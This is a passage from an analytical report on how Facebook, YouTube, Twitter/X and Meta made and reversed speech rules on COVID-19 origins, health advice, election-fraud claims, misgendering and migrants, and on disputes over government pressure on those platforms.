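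Facebook often demoted posts before fact-checkers had rated them. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) cite testimony from an employee of Meta, Facebook's parent company, that Facebook automatically demoted whatever its systems sent to fact-checkers, to give them time to investigate. Facebook cut the distribution of a video by the television host Tucker Carlson about a COVID-19 vaccine by 50 per cent for seven days while it awaited fact-checking.

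Removal was a separate, harsher penalty that Facebook at first reserved for misinformation that could lead to "imminent physical harm". Rosen's examples were the claims that drinking bleach cures the virus and that physical distancing doesn't slow its spread. By mid-April 2020 the company had removed hundreds of thousands of such posts, far fewer than it had labelled. In December it also started removing debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The February 2021 rule made the man-made claim subject to removal too, although the claim doesn't tell anyone to do anything dangerous. Facebook could also delete pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list, and it temporarily required the administrators of some offending groups to approve every post.

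Facebook's own figures weaken the case for removal, the harsher penalty. In March 2020, people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the post 95 per cent of the time, so removing the post could at most have prevented the remaining 5 per cent of views. However, Facebook did not say how often people opened similar posts without labels, so the figure doesn't show how much the labels achieved. Demotion had a drawback that removal lacked, because Facebook normally demoted posts without notifying users or offering an appeal. The source for this is an internal memo of April 2021 about vaccine posts, reproduced in an *Appendix* (2023) of exhibits that Republican members of Congress filed with a federal appeals court.

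The memo set out three options for posts that discouraged vaccination without breaking the rules: demoting them by 25 per cent, demoting them by 50 per cent or more, or removing them. It warned that removal "removes true content and personal opinions" and would give evidence to people who already suspected a cover-up. Several vaccine communication experts had told Facebook the same. According to the House Democrats, the memo is a draft, and the committee had no evidence that it reached Zuckerberg. The memo concerned vaccines, but its warning about cover-ups applies at least as well to the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, because people who believe that claim often suspect governments and scientists of hiding the truth.

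### Expert opinion in February and May 2021

When Facebook adopted the rule, most published scientific opinion supported its premise. In February 2020 the medical journal The Lancet had printed a letter from scientists condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. A month later five scientists published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in Nature Medicine. The paper, as quoted in *Visual timeline* by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, said that the virus was not a laboratory construct. The scientists also wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario" was plausible. The paper thus rejected both engineering and a laboratory leak, which may help explain why so many people later treated them as one claim.

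Facebook's staff could not have known how much doubt some scientists had expressed in private. The Nation's *Unredacted NIH E-mails Show Efforts to Rule Out a Lab Origin* describes how, in early 2020, leading scientists told Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's infectious disease institute, that the virus looked potentially "engineered". One of them, Kristian Andersen, later became lead author of the Nature Medicine paper. The emails show that people qualified to judge the engineering hypothesis had thought it worth investigating. They do not show that the paper was dishonest, since scientists can change their minds after studying a genome for several weeks. The Lancet letter had a conflict of interest, because its organiser, the zoologist Peter Daszak, had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the leak theory. The journal added a statement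 of competing interests only in June 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021).

Soave reports that Facebook asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, whether the virus was man-made, and that the CDC called this "technically possible" but "extremely unlikely". Soave doesn't give the date of the exchange. If it came before the rule, Facebook described the claim as debunked after the CDC had declined to rule it out.

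A WHO mission presented its findings in Wuhan on 9 February 2021, the day after Facebook announced the rule. Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, summarises the WHO as finding a laboratory origin "very unlikely". Outside scientists objected that the WHO had not received enough access or data to assess a leak properly. In May, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a deeper investigation. On 26 May, President Joe Biden announced that he had ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origins, and Facebook published its policy change the same day.

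None of these events supplied evidence that anyone had made the virus, but between February and May more credible people publicly called its origin an open question. This fits Facebook's internal explanation, in which staff told Zuckerberg that they had changed the rule because of "renewed debate" and that the issue was no longer settled. The rule depended on expert agreement, so it became hard to defend once experts disagreed in public, even if the probability of the claim had barely changed.

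Rebekah Tromble, who directs a research institute on data and democracy at George Washington University, defended such reversals in an interview with AFP. She said responsible organisations act on the best information they have and change their evaluations when new information arrives. Her argument is a better defence of labelling posts than of removing them, because users who see a labelled post can still weigh the claim against the correction.

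### The July 2021 emails

On 14 July 2021 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, asked his colleagues why they had been "removing—rather than demoting/labeling—claims that Covid is man made". He was preparing for an interview on a podcast hosted by Andy Slavitt, who had advised the White House on COVID-19 that spring and had repeatedly complained to Facebook about vaccine posts.

The reply came from the vice president of content policy, according to National Review. The executive wrote that Facebook had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and that the removals were part of the "more" package. Facebook had removed four claims that several fact-checkers had rated false, "even though we didn't have a harm assessment". The executive continued, "We shouldn't have done it." Facebook had stopped removing the man-made claim in May, the executive added, and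 was moving the other three, described only as "covid is new/patented", from removal to a lesser penalty that staff called "reduce and inform". The court copy in the *Appendix* is badly scanned in places, but the wording is clear in other publications of the email.

Some accounts of this reply leave out parts that affect its meaning. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, introduced it as an answer about censoring "the lab leak theory", and when it first quoted the reply as blaming pressure from the administration, it omitted the words "and others". Clegg had asked about the man-made claim and assumed that demoting or labelling it was a reasonable alternative. The executive's regret came right after the admission that nobody had assessed the harm. Neither of them wrote that the claim was true or that Facebook should have left it alone.

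The missing assessment matters because Facebook's original standard for removal required showing that a claim endangered people, as well as judging whether it was true. Fact-checkers had given Facebook reason to think the claim was probably false. But that doesn't justify removal if the harm is small, and Facebook had no estimate of the harm.

Facebook sometimes asked the CDC whether a false claim could contribute to vaccine refusals. It could plausibly have argued that the man-made claim did, because people who believed it might distrust the authorities promoting the vaccine. In its February announcement, Facebook listed the claim next to three claims about vaccines but did not explain the connection.

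### The dispute over government pressure

The House Judiciary Committee argues that the Biden White House caused the rule. Its strongest document is the June 2021 email to Zuckerberg, which says that Facebook began the removals "in response to public pressure and tense conversations with the new Administration" and calls the reversal "ultimately a bad outcome". Zuckerberg replied that the company often regrets it later when "we compromise our standards due to pressure from an administration in either direction". Staff recorded that he had asked them to review the decision later in the year. He had therefore treated the rule as provisional, although the public announcement called the claim debunked.

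The committee quotes the "tense conversations" in its main text but the "public pressure" only in a footnote. In the Democrats' letter, Jerrold Nadler, the committee's senior Democrat, emphasises the other influences, writing that a broad range of outside groups had raised the issue and that Facebook consulted the WHO before acting. The April memo partly supports this, since it records that the WHO was asking Facebook to remove much more vaccine content than it did. A senior Meta policy executive testified that the company treats outside views as a "signal" but makes its own decisions.

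The House Judiciary Committee Democrats also list requests that Facebook refused. White House staff wanted Facebook to delete a humorous meme discouraging vaccination, but the company left it up. Facebook also declined to promote the president's Instagram account after a technical fault kept it out of recommendations for two weeks. These refusals show that Facebook could resist specific requests, but they are weaker evidence about the February rule, because a company may reject individual demands and still adopt a broader policy to improve relations with the government.

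The dates complicate the Republican account. Facebook announced the rule when the Biden administration was 19 days old, and emailed the White House about it the same day. The hostile exchanges that the committee documents in most detail came later, so they can't have caused the rule. In late February White House staff gave "tough feedback" at a meeting, and in March Slavitt wrote that they were "considering our options on what to do about it". The committee itself says in a heading that Facebook acted "preemptively", which would mean that it anticipated what the new government wanted. An internal brief from March 2021 supports that possibility, since it mentions conversations about misinformation over the previous year with Biden's campaign, then his transition team and then his administration.

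Judging by these documents, political pressure was probably one cause of the rule, along with pressure from health bodies and the public. None of them records a White House demand to remove the man-made claim. By the committee's own account, Facebook later realised that the White House cared mainly about vaccine posts. Employees wrote the two most important emails in June and July, after the rule had become an embarrassment and when it was convenient to blame outsiders. But they were writing privately to their superiors, who had been there in February and could have contradicted them.

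In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued federal officials, alleging that they had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, issued a preliminary injunction against the officials. An appeals court largely agreed that officials had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but it struck out nearly all of the injunction's prohibitions and freed several agencies from it. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024) the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek the injunction because they had not adequately shown that the government caused their alleged harm. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

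The majority wrote that Facebook had announced the expansion of its COVID-19 policies in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with the company. The June email and the March brief make that sequence less clear, because both refer to conversations with Biden's staff that may have taken place before that announcement. The three dissenting justices thought the plaintiffs had made their case. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office quotes them as describing "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by high-ranking officials.

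The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening to punish social media companies unless they remove or suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions. The parties dated the agreement 23 March, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* reports that Doughty signed it.

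The order is narrower than its publicity suggested. For ten years, it covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Officials may still give companies information and say that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat. The injunction binds three bodies, but not the White House, whose staff had the "tense conversations" with Facebook. A future administration could therefore put the same kind of pressure on Facebook about another user's posts without breaching the order.

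The settlement also does not establish what happened in 2021. By 2026 the defendants belonged to the Trump administration, which agreed with the plaintiffs about the Biden administration's conduct, and the decree opens with President Donald Trump's accusation of censorship. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the original plaintiffs, had left the case after becoming head of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants. The parties also agreed that nobody should read the document as evidence or as an admission about any disputed fact. Yet Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the federal government censored Americans.

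### Evidence on the virus's origin since 2021

In August 2021, Biden's intelligence review reported that agencies disagreed about the virus's origin. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across agencies, favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy came to favour a laboratory origin in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence. In intelligence reports, low confidence means that the information is thin or open to several readings. The House Judiciary Committee did not mention the low confidence when it described the leak theory in 2024 as one that parts of the Biden administration "consider true", citing news reports about the FBI and the Department of Energy.

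The agencies were much closer to agreement on the claim Facebook had named, that the virus was man-made. According to a declassified intelligence summary from June 2023, almost all of them judged that it was not genetically engineered. An agency could hold that view and still suspect a laboratory accident, because laboratories in Wuhan collected and studied natural viruses.

The scientific case for natural spillover rests largely on evidence from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known patients lived near it, including some with no known connection to it. Swabs taken there in early 2020 contained traces of the virus, and some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Critics answer that investigators may have found more cases around the market because they looked hardest there. Nobody has identified an infected animal from the market, and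 finding both materials on one swab doesn't prove that a raccoon dog was infected.

In June 2025 the WHO's scientific advisory group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied information the group had requested, including details of work and safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories.

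If the rule covered only claims that the virus was man-made, Facebook's factual judgment has held up fairly well, since few experts who have studied the evidence believe that it was. If moderators also removed posts suggesting that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, they suppressed a possibility that remains open more than five years later. Either way, the May 2021 change did not depend on the laboratory theory being true. Facebook needed only to accept that the question was unsettled, or that it had never shown that the claim did enough harm to justify removal.

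### Facebook's other COVID-19 claims

Facebook still adopted new measures against vaccine misinformation after it reversed its ban on the man-made claim. It did so in August 2021, two months after Zuckerberg's remark about regretting compromises. An internal email published by the committee says that Facebook was looking for more aggressive options because of "continued criticism of our approach from the administration". The Democrats point out that none of the August measures involved removing posts, and that staff considered at least seven ideas, including removals that the company did not adopt. Both accounts can be right, since Facebook again responded to pressure but this time kept to penalties short of removal.

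The rest of the removal list lasted longer. Morris (2022), in *Facebook considers relaxing COVID-19 misinformation policies*, reports that by July 2022 Meta had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content, on subjects such as masks, distancing and how the virus spreads. That month it asked its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews its content decisions, whether it should label or demote such claims instead of removing them. Meta's reason was that life was returning to normal in countries with high vaccination rates, though it acknowledged that this was not so in countries with fewer vaccinations and weaker health systems.

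The Oversight Board answered in April 2023, advising Meta to keep removing misinformation likely to cause imminent physical harm for as long as the WHO's declaration of a global health emergency lasted, and to reassess each of the roughly 80 claims on the list. The WHO ended the emergency in May, and in June Meta limited the rules to countries that still had their own emergency declaration. Because this change was tied to the end of the WHO emergency, Meta could make it without deciding that any claim on the list was true. In 2021, by contrast, it had to explain why a claim it had called debunked was open to debate again.

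The milder penalty, "reduce and inform", has since weakened too. It relied on fact-checkers to rate posts, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

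## YouTube's rules on COVID-19 and the 2020 US election

Facebook banned individual claims about COVID-19 and had to edit its list when experts began to disagree publicly about one of them. YouTube, Google's video platform, also listed forbidden claims. Its general rule barred medical misinformation that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities on COVID-19, as Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported in July 2020. In December 2020, YouTube added a rule against claims that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome of that year's US presidential election.

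YouTube later reversed both rules. Official health advice changed during the pandemic, but the finding that fraud had not decided the election stayed the same, so the company needed a different reason to drop the election rule.

### A rule tied to official advice

YouTube was removing videos about COVID-19 before it had a policy written for them. In a letter to Congress dated 13 May, YouTube (2020) reported that it had reviewed thousands of videos with dangerous or misleading content about COVID-19 since February, and that automated systems had found the overwhelming majority. It had made most removals under an older ban on harmful or dangerous content, which covered videos promoting harmful substances as cures. YouTube published a separate COVID-19 policy the same month. According to its log of policy changes, YouTube extended that policy on 14 October 2020 to claims about COVID-19 vaccines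 that contradicted "expert consensus" from health authorities. In September 2021 it added guidelines on other approved vaccines.

The COVID-19 policy was an authority-indexed rule, one that forbids contradicting a named body and so changes when that body's advice does. To apply it, a reviewer had to work out what a video claimed and compare that with the body's current advice, so the same video could be judged differently at different times.

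Official advice on face masks, for example, changed within months. In March 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, said that neither the WHO nor the CDC recommended masks for the general public, according to a later report in The Washington Times (2020). The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April, but on 29 May Schumaker (2020), in *CDC and WHO offer conflicting advice on masks*, still described the two bodies as at odds. By 2 July the WHO had joined the CDC in encouraging masks, according to ABC News' *To wear a mask or not to wear a mask* (2020). Read literally, YouTube's rule would have treated two videos giving opposite advice on masks as follows.

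| Period in 2020 | CDC on masks for the public | WHO on masks for the public | Video: "Healthy people should wear masks" | Video: "Healthy people don't need masks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Not recommended | Not recommended | Contradicts both | Allowed |
| Mid-April to late May | Recommended | Not recommended | Contradicts the WHO | Contradicts the CDC |
| July | Recommended | Recommended | Allowed | Contradicts both |

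The March row is hypothetical because YouTube didn't publish the policy until May. The middle row shows a flaw in the policy's wording. It barred contradicting the WHO *or* a local authority, so when the two disagreed, siding with either one broke the rule.

YouTube does not appear to have removed videos for recommending masks that spring. Its policy targeted content posing "a serious risk of egregious harm", which gave reviewers a reason not to remove the mask videos. But Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, described the policy more broadly in a CNN interview that Gigafact quotes, saying that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would violate it.

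Statements about official advice can quickly become outdated. On 27 April 2020, a Facebook user wrote that the CDC recommended masks only for people with symptoms. Kertscher (2020), in *To fight COVID-19, CDC now says wear masks in public*, rated the post false for PolitiFact, although its claim had been accurate until 24 days earlier.

When a rule depends on an authority's advice, someone at YouTube has to notice when the advice changes, rewrite the examples that reviewers use and adjust the software that looks for violations. An earlier edition of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, which still included COVID-19 claims, warned that changes to the policy might lag behind new guidance. During that delay, reviewers may enforce advice that the authority has abandoned. The penalties could be heavy, since three strikes within 90 days ended a channel.

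### For and against deferring to health authorities

A video company employs few people who can judge an epidemiological study, and in early 2020 YouTube had thousands of videos to judge quickly. Health agencies have such experts and publish their conclusions, so YouTube could adopt those instead of reaching its own. Anyone who doubted a removal could check it by comparing the video with the WHO's published advice. Deferring to the agencies also worked well for the examples Wojcicki gave Congress, such as the claim that 5G phone towers cause COVID-19 symptoms, which no later change in advice has supported.

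It worked less well for masks, because the early advice may have been mistaken even on the evidence of the time. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University who directs a WHO centre there, said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2020) that people who had read the official guidance would have answered "no" if asked whether masks work. He said this "wouldn't have been correct" on the science already known. If Gostin is right, the authorities needed people to point out existing evidence, and strict enforcement of a rule like YouTube's would have removed those people's videos.

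Official advice also combines facts with practical judgments. An agency might decline to recommend masks because supplies are short, without believing that masks are useless. A rule against contradicting the advice then restricts speech on the basis of the agency's opinion about what people should do.

The best-known dispute over the mask rule involved Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky. On 10 August 2021 YouTube suspended him for seven days and removed a video in which he claimed that cloth masks don't prevent infection, according to the Associated Press' *YouTube suspends Rand Paul after misleading video on masks*. It had already removed another of his videos that month. In the second video, according to a transcript from his Senate office, Paul cited two peer-reviewed studies and complained that YouTube had removed the first because he "dared to contradict Dr. Fauci and the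 government". YouTube therefore removed an objection to its own rule along with the claim about masks.

Paul may still have been wrong. McCarthy (2021), in *Examining the false claims that got Rand Paul, Marjorie Taylor Greene suspended*, checked his claims for PolitiFact and called masks an effective tool. In a letter to YouTube, Paul's fellow Republican senator Marco Rubio (2021) compared Paul's remarks to those of Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had advised Biden on COVID-19. Osterholm had said on television that medical professionals did the public a disservice by not pointing out how ineffective cloth face coverings were. Rubio asked whether YouTube would have suspended Osterholm too. Rubio was defending a colleague, and Paul and Osterholm may have drawn different conclusions from the same doubt. But that doubt was about cloth masks, and YouTube's statement on the suspension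 referred to claims that "masks are ineffective", without distinguishing between types.

YouTube later added an exception to the policy for videos discussing the results of a specific medical study, if they did not aim to promote misinformation. A scientist could therefore report a finding that conflicted with official advice, but a video concluding that the advice was wrong risked removal.

### The end of the separate COVID-19 rules

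In August 2023 YouTube reorganised its medical rules around prevention, treatment and denial that a disease exists, saying it needed a framework that "holds up in the long term" (YouTube, 2023). In the same announcement, which is quoted in ZDNET's *YouTube is cracking down on videos with medical misinformation*, YouTube conceded that "specific medical guidance can change over time" and said it was targeting harmful information in areas of "well-studied scientific consensus".

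YouTube ended several of its COVID-19 rules at that point. In December 2021 the policy had still barred claims that wearing a mask is dangerous, according to The Federalist's *Google-Owned YouTube Threatens To Ban Users Who Question Mask Effectiveness* (2021), a critical article in a conservative magazine. The edition organised around the new categories didn't mention masks, but it still barred other COVID-19 claims, such as that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin treats the disease.

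YouTube has given different dates and reasons for retiring its remaining COVID-19 rules. According to Stieber (2025), in *Google*, the company's lawyers said the rules ended in 2023 or 2024, but YouTube's log lists the merger of the COVID-19 policy into the general one under March 2025. The log sometimes runs late. It listed the vaccine changes of September 2021 under November, for example, so the rules may have lapsed before the end of 2024. In the log, YouTube attributes the merger to "evolving" guidance from health authorities, but in the July 2026 edition of its *Medical misinformation policy* it cites "the reduced burden of disease". New guidance can mean that a forbidden claim no longer contradicts official advice, while a reduced burden of disease only makes the claim less dangerous.

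YouTube withdrew its separate COVID-19 rules but still judges medical claims against official guidance. Its current policy forbids contradicting that guidance on the safety and efficacy of any approved vaccine in use, wording that includes COVID-19 vaccines. In October 2025 YouTube extended the policy to claims that nicotine is not addictive or that tobacco is not harmful.

The current policy no longer refers to the WHO, and YouTube gives no reason for the change. Relying on local health authorities alone avoids the conflict that arose over masks, but it also makes the rule depend more on each country's government. In her letter to Congress, Wojcicki treated the CDC as a local health authority. The CDC now answers to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who sued Google in 2023 after YouTube repeatedly removed his videos under its vaccine rules, as Daily Caller News Foundation notes.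 The policy still lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an example of forbidden content, and that entry stays in force until YouTube edits it, regardless of what the CDC's current leaders advise.

### The election rule and the weighing of harm

YouTube tied its election rule to a completed legal process. US states had to settle disputes over their results by the "safe harbor" deadline of 8 December 2020 if they wanted Congress to treat those results as conclusive. After that deadline, YouTube began removing videos which alleged that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome, but only if they were uploaded on or after 9 December. It later applied similar rules to elections in Germany and Brazil.

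On 2 June 2023, YouTube stopped removing such claims about 2020 and other past US presidential elections. It explained the decision in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*. After tens of thousands of removals, the company accepted that the rule curbed some misinformation but thought it could also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It added that a democracy needs open debate, even about ideas "based on disproven assumptions".

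YouTube still called the fraud claims false and cited no new evidence about the election. The courts had not changed their conclusion either. Raskin (2025), a letter from Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, says more than 80 judges rejected the claims in over 60 lawsuits.

The crude model in the first section weighed the harm *H* only against *p* × *V*, the expected loss from removing a true claim. It can't explain this decision, because nearly any harm justifies removal when *p* is almost zero. YouTube's argument depends on a second loss, *C*. Even when a claim is false, removing it takes away citizens' chance to argue about it. Removal then makes sense only when *H* is greater than *p* × *V* + *C*. Suppose the claim was certainly false throughout, so *p* stayed at zero, and *C* stayed at 4. The rule was justified if *H* was 10 in the weeks after the election,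 but no longer justified if *H* had fallen to 3 by 2023.

These numbers are invented, and YouTube published none of its own. When Axios asked how the company had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson pointed to the announcement (*Scoop*, 2023). The risk of violence had plausibly fallen, since the dispute over who would take office in 2021 was long over. However, the next presidential campaign had begun. YouTube treated the campaign as a reason to allow more debate, but the campaign could also have made false claims about fraud more harmful.

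Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected in VOA's *Experts Divided as YouTube Reverses Policy on Election Misinformation* that YouTube was welcoming election deniers back to undermine trust in democratic institutions. Others told VOA that the policy had caused YouTube to remove legitimate content. YouTube didn't clearly address the harm Barrett described in its explanation. People can lose confidence in elections without anyone becoming violent, and videos repeating the claim for years might damage that confidence more than a burst of them in one winter.

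YouTube's treatment of Brazil also suggests that the passage of time was not the whole reason. Since 31 January 2025, it has kept the rule only for Brazil's presidential elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. The oldest was by then more than ten years old, while YouTube had dropped the American rule after two and a half years. The company may see a greater danger in Brazil or face different legal demands there, but it gives no reason in its log.

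### Alphabet's letter to Congress

On 23 September 2025 Daniel Donovan, a lawyer for Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. The Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* quotes him as saying that senior Biden officials "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" and pressed the company about COVID-19 content that did not violate its policies. According to Reason (2025), Donovan also wrote that the administration had "created a political atmosphere" intended to influence platforms, and that it was "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to attempt to dictate moderation.

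He described YouTube's reliance on health authorities as "well-intentioned" but wrote that it should "never come at the expense of public debate". This is close to the main objection to rules that follow an authority's position, yet YouTube added its nicotine rule the following month.

Donovan complained that the Biden administration had asked Alphabet to remove videos that the company's policies allowed. He did not blame the administration for the policies themselves, writing that Alphabet "continued to develop and enforce its policies independently". YouTube had adopted the COVID-19 policy, its first vaccine rule and the election rule in 2020, while Trump was president.

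Raskin replied in October that the letter "reads like a coerced confession". He argued that it was inconsistent with the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees, none of whom had described coercion or undue pressure from the Biden administration. One senior executive, for example, did not recall changing the vaccine policy in late 2021 because of pressure. But the letter and the testimony conflict less than he claims, because several of the answers he quotes are statements about what a witness could remember, and officials can press a company repeatedly without coercing it.

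Some circumstantial evidence supports Raskin's suspicion that Alphabet was responding to the Trump administration. Within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Google was also seeking federal contracts, as Washington Examiner's *Google extends olive branch to conservatives as it seeks federal contracts* (2025) points out, and faced several federal antitrust cases. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround* that the antitrust cases could be connected to YouTube's recent changes, but that he had no direct evidence. He also thought the company might have concluded that it had removed too much speech.

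YouTube dropped the election rule and began loosening the COVID-19 rules in 2023, when Biden was president, although House Republicans were already investigating the company by that June. Pressure from the Trump administration is therefore a less plausible explanation for these changes than for the letter's timing and the offer to readmit banned creators, which came more than two years after the election rule ended.

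### Readmitting banned creators

Donovan promised a chance to return for "all creators" whose channels YouTube had terminated for repeatedly violating COVID-19 and election rules that no longer applied. On 9 October 2025 YouTube opened a pilot programme for "some" terminated creators. Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) reported that it was particularly intended for people banned under the retired rules, but the published terms don't guarantee them a place. YouTube considers whether an applicant's violations were "particularly severe or persistent", which could count against the repeat violators covered by Donovan's promise.

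Applicants must wait a year after their termination. YouTube excludes anyone it banned for copyright infringement and anyone who violated its Creator Responsibility policies, which can cover conduct outside the platform. Successful applicants get a new channel without their old subscribers, and may re-upload old videos that comply with the current rules.

An appeal is more valuable because success restores the original channel. YouTube judges appeals by the rules in force at the time of the appeal, so a creator can benefit if YouTube has since dropped a rule. However, the right to appeal expires after a year. A creator banned in January 2021 for election claims would have lost that right in January 2022, 17 months before YouTube dropped the rule.

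The early results were uneven. According to the Washington Examiner, YouTube restored the original channel of Sneako, a streamer it had banned for three years under its COVID-19 rules. Tim Gionet, another streamer, had to start a new channel, and said YouTube had told him his ban was for hate speech. YouTube terminated the new channels that Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes, two far-right broadcasters, opened outside the application process. Creators who start again can lose most of their subscribers. Joseph Mercola had more than 300,000 when YouTube ended his medical channel in 2021 over vaccine claims. He began posting again in March 2024, before the pilot existed, and had about 27,800 in October 2025.

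YouTube's announcement and help page do not include the number of channels that have returned. In August 2026 YouTube still described the programme as a "gradual pilot" and warned that some creators who met the initial criteria might not yet see the option to apply.

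## Twitter's and Meta's rules on speech about gender identity and immigration

Twitter's ban on misgendering and Meta's rules on insults to migrants and gay people rested mainly on moral judgments. People could agree on what a post said and still disagree about whether it wronged anyone. By contrast, evidence could in principle settle most of the claims that Facebook and YouTube banned during the pandemic, such as the claim that the virus was man-made.

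### Twitter's ban on misgendering

In 2018, Twitter added misgendering (referring to a person as a gender they do not identify with) and deadnaming (using the name a transgender person had before transition) to its hateful conduct policy. A court order in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2019) records an allegation that it did so in late October. The policy prohibited targeting people with repeated slurs, tropes or other degrading content. Engadget's *Twitter quietly reversed its policies to allow for intentional deadnaming and misgendering* quotes the new sentence, which gave "targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals" as an example.

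In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Twitter said that such speech had always violated the policy and that the sentence only added specifics. Critics saw it as a new restriction on a political opinion. A few weeks earlier, Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, had told a House committee that the company did not consider political viewpoints in any of its policies.

The sentence could be read narrowly, as covering a user who kept calling a particular transgender woman "he" to degrade her. Meghan Murphy, the freelance journalist who brought the lawsuit, described Twitter applying the policy much more broadly. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Beats Suit From User Banned Over ‘Misgendering’ Tweets* (2021), she said Twitter had forced her to remove tweets that included "men aren't women" and a question about how trans women differ from men, neither of which names a target. Twitter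 suspended her account permanently. In January 2021, a California appeals court ruled that her claims were barred by the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from many lawsuits over moderation, so the ruling doesn't show whether Twitter had applied its policy correctly.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In April 2023 the company deleted the sentence about misgendering without announcing it. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ advocacy organisation, noticed the change, and archived copies of the page suggest it happened on 8 April. Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter had also decided to put warning labels on some potentially hateful tweets that it would previously have removed. The Berlin research institute HIIG points out that Twitter kept its general ban on attacking people over their gender identity. A moderator could still treat a campaign of misgendering as an attack, but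 no longer had an explicit instruction to do so.

A much weaker version of the rule returned in 2024, after Twitter became X. Ars Technica noticed that X now promised to reduce the visibility of posts that purposefully used the wrong pronouns or a transgender person's former name. After complaints from the right, X added "where required by local laws" to the start of the promise, according to Engadget's *X walks back its misgendering policy after right-wing complaints*. X's *California Terms of Service Report* quotes the clause with that condition, dates the update to 3 March 2024, and says it was made to align with local laws.

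The clause was still in X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) policy in June 2026. Under this clause, X acts only after hearing from the person targeted, and it then makes the post less visible. Users could lose their accounts for misgendering under the old rule. The policy doesn't name the laws it refers to, so users can't tell from it where the clause applies.

Musk gave his view in June 2023, two months after the company deleted the original rule. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, quotes him as writing that declining to use someone's preferred pronouns is "at most rude and certainly breaks no laws". He added that he used them himself out of good manners. On this view, using someone's preferred pronouns is a matter of etiquette, which a platform should not enforce. Supporters of the 2018 rule thought that deliberate misgendering degrades a person and would be wrong even if no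 authority or custom forbade it.

### Meta's new policy of January 2025

Meta changed its rules far more than Twitter had. On 7 January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta would drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

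Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct". The policy still covers attacks on people, not concepts or institutions, because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. Meta puts the violations it considers most severe in Tier 1 and the rest in Tier 2. The policy protects migrants only from Tier 1 violations. The main changes appear in the text and change log of Meta's *Hateful conduct* page and in the Oversight Board's account of the revision.

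| Kind of statement | Before 7 January 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A protected group doesn't exist | Banned | Ban deleted |
| "I don't like" a protected group | Banned | No longer listed |
| A group is mentally ill | Banned | Allowed if based on gender or sexual orientation |
| One sex or gender should stay out of a space | Published exception for health and support groups only | Exception extended to bathrooms, sports and specific schools |
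| Most migrants are thieves | Banned | Allowed |
| Most migrants are rapists | Banned | Banned |

Meta's exemption for allegations of mental illness cites "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". Meta also permitted arguments for keeping one gender out of military, police and teaching jobs, and the same arguments about gay people if based on religious belief. It deleted a statement that hate speech may promote offline violence, and a rule against blaming a protected group for creating or spreading the coronavirus. That rule was similar to the hypothetical ban on blaming people from region R for disease D.

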